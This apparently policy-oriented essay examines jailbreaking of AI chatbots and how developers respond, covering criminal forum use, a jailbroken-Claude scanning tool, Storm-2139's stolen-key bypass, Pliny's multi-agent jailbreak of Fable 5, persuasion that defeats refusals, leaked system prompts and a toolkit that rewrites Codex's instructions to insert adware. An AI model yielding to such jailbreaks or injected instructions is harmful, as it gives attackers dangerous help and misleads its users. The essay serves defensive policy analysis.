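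Altered models affect the case for tolerating jailbreaking to varying degrees. An adult-fiction user who runs one at home no longer needs to jailbreak a company's chatbot, and a company can more easily defend a strict policy when its customers have an alternative. Opponents of corporate control also get much of what they want. Some businesses serve such customers. Venice.ai, for example, paid a well-known maker of altered models to produce one for its service.

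Criminals also benefit. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found criminals on underground forums sharing scripts for building cheap substitutes for the malicious chatbots that others sell.

Safeguards on commercial models can still be useful. Open models trail the best commercial ones by several months, according to the Singapore Consensus. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, users complained that the models they could run themselves were slower and much less useful. A few months' delay helps if defenders use it to find and repair the flaws that a stronger model can exploit, but it helps less with something like a pathogen recipe, which defenders can't patch.

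### What criminals do with jailbreaks

The best evidence on ordinary cybercriminals comes from Hughes and colleagues. They searched an archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts and found 97,895 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI. Two researchers analyzed 3,203 of them closely, and the team later added a sample that runs to July 2026.

Early on, sellers advertised chatbots made for crime. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but few reported that the products were useful. The people behind one product eventually shut it down and admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot. They said anyone could do as well by using a well-known jailbreak on ChatGPT.

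Jailbreaking the main commercial chatbots has become harder. Since late 2024, forum users have complained that jailbreaks are difficult to find and usually last between a few days and a week. Jailbreaking was still a major concern in 2026, but the methods had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues saw no significant sign that jailbroken models had helped beginners learn to hack or build working tools. People who could already program saved time, mostly on routine tasks that needed no jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards have made it harder for novices to use AI for crime at scale, which counts against the view that safeguards have no real effect.

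AI had caught on more in high-volume schemes that earn little from each victim or visitor, such as spam websites and romance scams. The scam e-mails that the programmer in Leeds tested belong to this kind of business, where saving a little labor matters more than expert skill.

The forums mostly show low-level criminals, not governments or organized gangs. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people who use AI successfully may keep quiet about it, but they argue that real gains would have left more traces, because a seller with a working method has a strong reason to boast about it. This argument is convincing for sellers, but less so for fraudsters who would only help their competitors by talking.

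*Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on research by Cato CTRL, part of Cato Networks, into a Russian-speaking criminal who goes by Trim. On March 31, 2026, Trim posted a tutorial on a forum about jailbreaking Claude. By June 21, Trim was selling a tool on the same forum that scans websites for weaknesses, using jailbroken Claude models together with a Chinese model and 14 conventional scanning programs. Trim claimed to have built it around a $4 access key from a Telegram reseller.

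The case shows how quickly somebody can turn a jailbreak into a product, but not how well the product works. Trim's promise of a full report in under ten minutes is advertising, and the conventional scanners may account for much of what the product does. Trim was still offering free access to the first 50 testers, and Mascellino doesn't mention any victims or paying customers.

It also does not show how much criminals depend on hobbyists, since the tool Trim sold was based on techniques from Trim's own tutorial. Criminals could be copying prompts from Reddit or from libraries such as Libertas every day, and researchers studying forums would miss it unless the criminals discussed where they got the prompts. The makers of the failed crime chatbot evidently thought public jailbreaks were good enough, but that is one group's remark about an older model.

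Developers are better placed to find out how people use published jailbreak prompts. When a prompt appears in a public library, a company could count how many accounts send it over the following week and how many of those ask for something seriously harmful, then check whether those accounts had tried to do so before. Reworded copies would be harder to trace, and the count would miss any use on open-weight models. But even a rough count would help show whether removing a library would hinder criminals or mainly inconvenience the researchers who use it.

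## How developers treat jailbreaking communities

When someone publicly jailbreaks a model, the developer has to decide how to respond to the person as well as the prompt. Companies have closed jailbreakers' accounts, sued people, denied that a jailbreak occurred, and paid jailbreakers to continue under supervision. Sometimes they have changed the model to allow the requests it used to refuse.

### Bans

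OpenAI banned Pliny the Liberator and later reinstated the account. If the company meant the ban as a deterrent, it failed, because Pliny was still announcing jailbreaks in July 2026. A ban does little harm to a famous jailbreaker, who can post about it and still use other companies' models. It also deprives the developer of information, because its staff can see new prompts while Pliny is still working on them, as long as Pliny uses a known account.

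According to *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, OpenAI also takes the milder step of sending warnings when activity on an account raises concerns about its rules. A warning suits people who have reworded a request a few times and may not know they did anything wrong. Another OpenAI help page lists both sexual content and child exploitation among the common reasons for closing an account. The list doesn't show that OpenAI treats the two alike, but a novelist can't tell from it how much a love scene would put their account at risk.

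Public attention may affect a user's chance of reversing a mistaken ban. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI. He complained on X, the post went viral, and Anthropic restored his account a few hours later (*Anthropic Banned OpenClaw's Creator From Claude. Then Reinstate Him*, 2026). *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the ban of a customer who had no such audience. The customer says OpenAI closed the account over ordinary programming work and instantly rejected a second appeal, and that they then moved to a competitor.

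Neither person was known for jailbreaking. The second complaint is unverified, and people who deserved their bans also say they did nothing wrong. But a company could easily check for a pattern by comparing how often it reverses bans for people with large followings and for everyone else.

### Microsoft's lawsuit

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft says the group collected access keys that Azure OpenAI Service customers had accidentally exposed, used them to get into the customers' accounts, and bypassed the safeguards. The group then resold the access with instructions for making forbidden content, and some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent, according to Microsoft.

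In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Two months later it named four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images. It relies on laws including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and trademark and racketeering law.

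Microsoft's lawsuit is a poor guide to what might happen to someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account. Microsoft mainly alleges that the defendants broke in with stolen keys, which would be unauthorized access on almost any reading of the law. Three of the defendants gained access but apparently made nothing that violated Microsoft's rules.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members then began blaming one another, and several suspected members e-mailed the company's lawyers to accuse somebody else. Others posted the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs online. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and was preparing referrals to police in several countries.

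Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a running record of its cases, says the seizures cut off the group's revenue. It mentions arrests or prison sentences in some other cases, but only seized domains in this one. The lawsuit probably put this group out of business for a while, but it didn't end the trade in cheap access. In 2026, the Russian-speaking criminal Trim claimed to be running a hacking tool on a $4 key from a reseller.

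### Denying that it was a jailbreak

Anthropic responded to Pliny's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 by disputing what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after the model launched in June 2026, Pliny said that a method using several AI agents had extracted useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also published what were supposedly the model's system instructions.

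According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, but that the classifiers guarding against the worst risks run separately and were still working. The company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained publicly available general information. It also said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

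The point about the classifiers is important and probably right. If a jailbreak works on the model but not on the classifier, an attacker still doesn't get help with a bioweapon. The point about other models is also plausible, since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Pliny's method may have involved other models too. But only Anthropic can check this against its records. The usage review is weaker evidence, because monitoring often misses successful jailbreaks.

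The denial didn't settle the matter in public. By June 23, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, had told readers that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", without mentioning Anthropic's objections. By then, as Willison noted, the company had also responded to Amazon's report, calling its finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic may be right that one finding isn't a jailbreak and that another isn't a universal one, but a reader who hears both claims could easily conclude that the company will always find a reason why a jailbreak doesn't count.

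Anthropic could have avoided the argument over the word by saying that Pliny got past the model's own refusals but not the classifiers, and that the answers were harmless. It could then have asked Pliny to show the full conversations to an outside specialist, who wouldn't need Anthropic's records to judge whether the answers were harmless.

### Paying jailbreakers

Many people jailbreak models for the challenge, so a developer can offer them a better one. The security company Gray Swan has done this since September 2024 through its Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the most successful participant on the original Arena was a lawyer in Melbourne.

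Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026 with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios came out each week until November 2. The rules require a person to direct each AI agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't.

The new contest covers only prompt injections against agents, which reflects what companies now sell and worry about, so it is not really aimed at people who jailbreak chatbots. Setting up such an attack takes more technical skill than jailbreaking a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. The Arena's Discord server still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson told Kahn that the community "definitely would be shrinking" without a lot of effort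 by the company.

If the prize money were shared equally among those members, each would get $20, so most of them must be there for something other than money. Gray Swan seems to understand this. It has added easier challenges that stay open between contests, certificates that participants can show to employers, and a way for the best participants to join paid tests of real systems. It also runs private contests for developers, in which vetted participants sign an NDA and sometimes test models without their usual safeguards.

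Prizes don't persuade every jailbreaker to report privately. In August 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models and announced a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks in them. According to Dataconomy (2025), Pliny announced a jailbreak on X instead of submitting it privately, and said the models had produced material on drugs, a nerve agent and malware. A private report would have achieved less than usual because the models were open-weight. Still, the episode shows that a large prize may not tempt someone who wants an immediate audience.

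### Concessions

A developer can also stop blocking requests it had little reason to block. Anthropic did this when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier and let Fable 5.1 carry out more searches for security flaws. These changes should have removed some people's reason to look for a jailbreak, though there are no public figures on how many stopped.

An adult mode, which permits sexual content for users who have proved their age, might satisfy fiction writers. The rules against sexual images of real people and any sexual content involving children would have to stay, so an adult mode would not and should not have helped Storm-2139's customers. Its main drawback is the age check, because some people would rather run an altered open-weight model at home than give a chatbot company both their passport and a record of their sexual fantasies.

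Under verified access, a professional such as a security engineer or a virologist proves who they are and what work they do, and the developer lifts particular blocks for that account. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners is a strict version of verified access. A looser version could admit individuals, which would help competent people who don't work for a large organization.

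Storm-2139's members got around Microsoft's vetting by using stolen keys from customers who had already been accepted. A key that also allows exploit writing would be worth much more to a thief. A developer could make stolen keys less useful by having them expire quickly and work only from the customer's own network. It could also leave the biology classifiers on for security engineers, who don't need them off. If an account's requests suddenly change, the developer should call the customer.

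### The case for jailbreaking in public

Jailbreakers say that they expose false assurances. When a company announces that its safeguards held for a thousand hours, the public has few ways to check, and a jailbreak on launch day is evidence anyone can understand. Jailbreakers also say that they defend access to information against a handful of companies and do unpaid work that red teams charge for.

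The argument that public jailbreaks expose false assurances was stronger when nobody else was checking. UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every leading model it tested, as Davies has said publicly, so people don't need Pliny to learn that safeguards can fail. But outsiders with no obligations to the developer are still useful, because the institute depends on developers for much of its access and participants in the highest-paying bounties may not talk about what they found.

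Public jailbreaks give developers some free testing because engineers can learn from the prompts, but screenshots usually omit the success rate, the model version and the failed attempts. 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks, argues that one viral bypass matters less than the dozens that already work without attracting attention. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is probably right that a model's performance against a large catalog of jailbreaks is more informative than its worst failure posted on X.

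Developers answer that public prompts arm people who could never have found them on their own. Whether this is true depends on how hard the jailbreak was to find. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), all four refused at first and then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* describes research at the Wharton business school suggesting that models may give way to many of the persuasion tactics that work on people. If ordinary lying and persuasion are enough to jailbreak a model, a published prompt adds little to what people can already do.

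A reader of Schneier's blog wrote of Fable 5 that Pliny had apparently needed a whole toolbox of tricks and years of practice, and that the vast majority of users couldn't do the same. The reader meant this to be reassuring, but it is also the best argument against publishing jailbreaks. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum saves only ten minutes if an expert could find it that quickly, but if it took the expert seven hours, they get skilled work they might never have managed alone. Publishing a working prompt therefore does more harm as safeguards improve, and a custom that was mostly harmless in 2023 may not be harmless now.

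Developers also say that each break leads to stricter filters for everyone. The best-documented example is the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5, which blocks more harmless coding requests than before. But Anthropic added it after a private report from Amazon and a government order, not after a hobbyist's post, and has since loosened some of its filters. Developers also decide how strict to make their filters. The claim is more convincing when a working prompt appears on X, because the company has to block it the same day and will probably block too much.

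Public jailbreak tools may also harm the people who use them. A toolkit called Haiou changes the instructions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so that its answers keep advertising a third-party service that sells access to AI models (The Hacker News, *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit*, 2026). The same method could presumably insert something worse than advertisements.

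### Four kinds of content

Jailbreaks that produce crude language are the easiest case. A prompt that makes a chatbot swear doesn't help anyone do serious harm, and tightening filters in response mostly frustrates people with legitimate uses, such as novelists. Few people rely on a model never being rude, so the jailbreak doesn't reveal an important failure either. Businesses that sell to children have more reason to care, but they can add their own filters. Publishing these prompts is fine, and developers should usually ignore them.

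Jailbreakers have a better case for leaking system instructions than developers have for keeping them secret. Customers have a legitimate interest in knowing what a company tells its model to say about politics, competitors or the company itself. The text that Pliny released supposedly described Fable 5's personality, tone and rules for refusing. Such text could show attackers which defenses to expect, but a safeguard that fails once people know about it wasn't strong. Models also sometimes invent their instructions, so a leak proves little until somebody confirms it. Anthropic already publishes Claude's instructions, which removes most of the appeal of leaking them. The case for leaking is weaker when a small business has put private information in its instructions, even if doing so was unwise.

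Help with cyberattacks is harder to judge because defenders need much of the same help. Willison (2026) points out that coding models exist to fix bugs, and that security flaws are the most important bugs to fix. The argument about access to information is strong for a prompt that only gets a model to review code, but much weaker for a jailbreak that lets an agent work through a whole attack. Callahan (2026) reports in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* that the security firm Irregular confirmed GPT-5.6 could find previously unknown flaws in systems already in use. In their study of cybercrime forums, Hughes and colleagues found little sign that jailbreaks had turned beginners into hackers, which counts against the developers' claim so far. But few if any of the jailbreaks on those forums were as powerful as the ones UK AISI found. Someone who finds a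 jailbreak that powerful should keep it private until a retest shows that the fix works.

Developers are right to want working jailbreak prompts for biological weapons kept private. People can make informed decisions without seeing them, and those harmed would have no way to protect themselves. The argument about access has some force for biology students whose harmless questions get blocked, but they need a better classifier rather than a universal jailbreak. The argument about false assurances is strongest for biology, where a company's assurances matter most. Someone who has jailbroken a model in this area should be free to say that it happened, on which version, and whether the company has fixed it, but the NDAs attached to the biology bounties forbid this.

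### Pliny's unpublished technique

In July 2026, Pliny announced a technique, claiming it worked on all the leading models, but promised to withhold it for a "responsible disclosure period". Pliny gave fear of model bans as a reason. Less than a year earlier, Pliny had publicly jailbroken GPT-OSS within about a day of its release.

The fear was reasonable, since one jailbreak report had led to the suspension of Fable 5 the month before. Someone who wants models to be free doesn't want them switched off, and a technique that worked on every leading model might have put all of them at risk.

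As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have confirmed the claim publicly, and it is unclear whether Pliny sent the technique to any developer. Waiting protects people only if someone uses the time to fix the problem. If Pliny told the companies, this was coordinated disclosure by one of the people least expected to practice it. If not, the technique may still work, and anyone else could find it.

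An announcement without a demonstration is also easy to make, attracts attention and can't be disproved. Given Pliny's record, though, a developer would be unwise to dismiss one for those reasons. The developer could offer to watch a demonstration on one model, which would take only an afternoon, and ask for no more secrecy than it needs to make the repair.

Pliny's restraint is one person's decision, so it doesn't prove that bans work, though some officials may take it that way. The fear behind that decision could also persuade other people to say nothing to anyone, including the developer.

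### Which response suits which group

No single policy fits all of these people, and a company often won't know at first which group it is dealing with. It makes sense to start with the mildest response that would protect third parties. The table lists suggestions for each group and a sign that the response has gone wrong.

| Group | Response | Sign that it has backfired |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | Ignore crude output, warn before banning, and invite them to public challenges | They stop posting openly and trade prompts in closed groups |
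| Prompt collectors | Ask them to hold back prompts that still work, and use the old ones as tests | A takedown demand leads other people to copy the library |
| Fiction and role-play users | Allow more for invented adults, with an age check if necessary | Writers share jailbreaks for scenes that any bookshop sells |
| Blocked professionals | Verified access, and a person who reads appeals | Experts leave for a competitor or a model without refusals |
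| Opponents of corporate control | Publish system instructions and explain the rules, but don't give way on weapons | A leak shows that the published instructions were incomplete |
| Reputation seekers | Reply quickly, give credit, and agree on a date when they can talk | They post first and write to the company afterwards, or never |
| Criminals | Bans, reports to the police, and lawsuits where there is theft or resale | Honest testers hire lawyers before they send a report |

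Politeness probably helps developers most with jailbreakers who seek reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers publish on X because the alternative is an NDA with no end date. They also mention an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, as a reminder of what can happen when a company makes legal threats or breaks its promises. Anthropic reportedly left Dave Kuszmar's reports unanswered, though a reply would have taken little effort, and outlets such as iGuRu.gr ended up running stories about him.

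A company can use data it already has to check whether its reporting channels put people off. It could track the share of serious jailbreaks it learns about through private reports rather than in public, and the share of people who report a second jailbreak after their first. If both shares are falling, the channels are probably driving people away, even if the company's stated policy is welcoming.

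A drop in public jailbreaks could mean that the safeguards have improved or that people have stopped sharing what they find. The company's own red team can help distinguish the two. The safeguards have probably improved if its testers now need days instead of hours to find a jailbreak. If they still need only hours, other people are probably finding jailbreaks too and not disclosing them.
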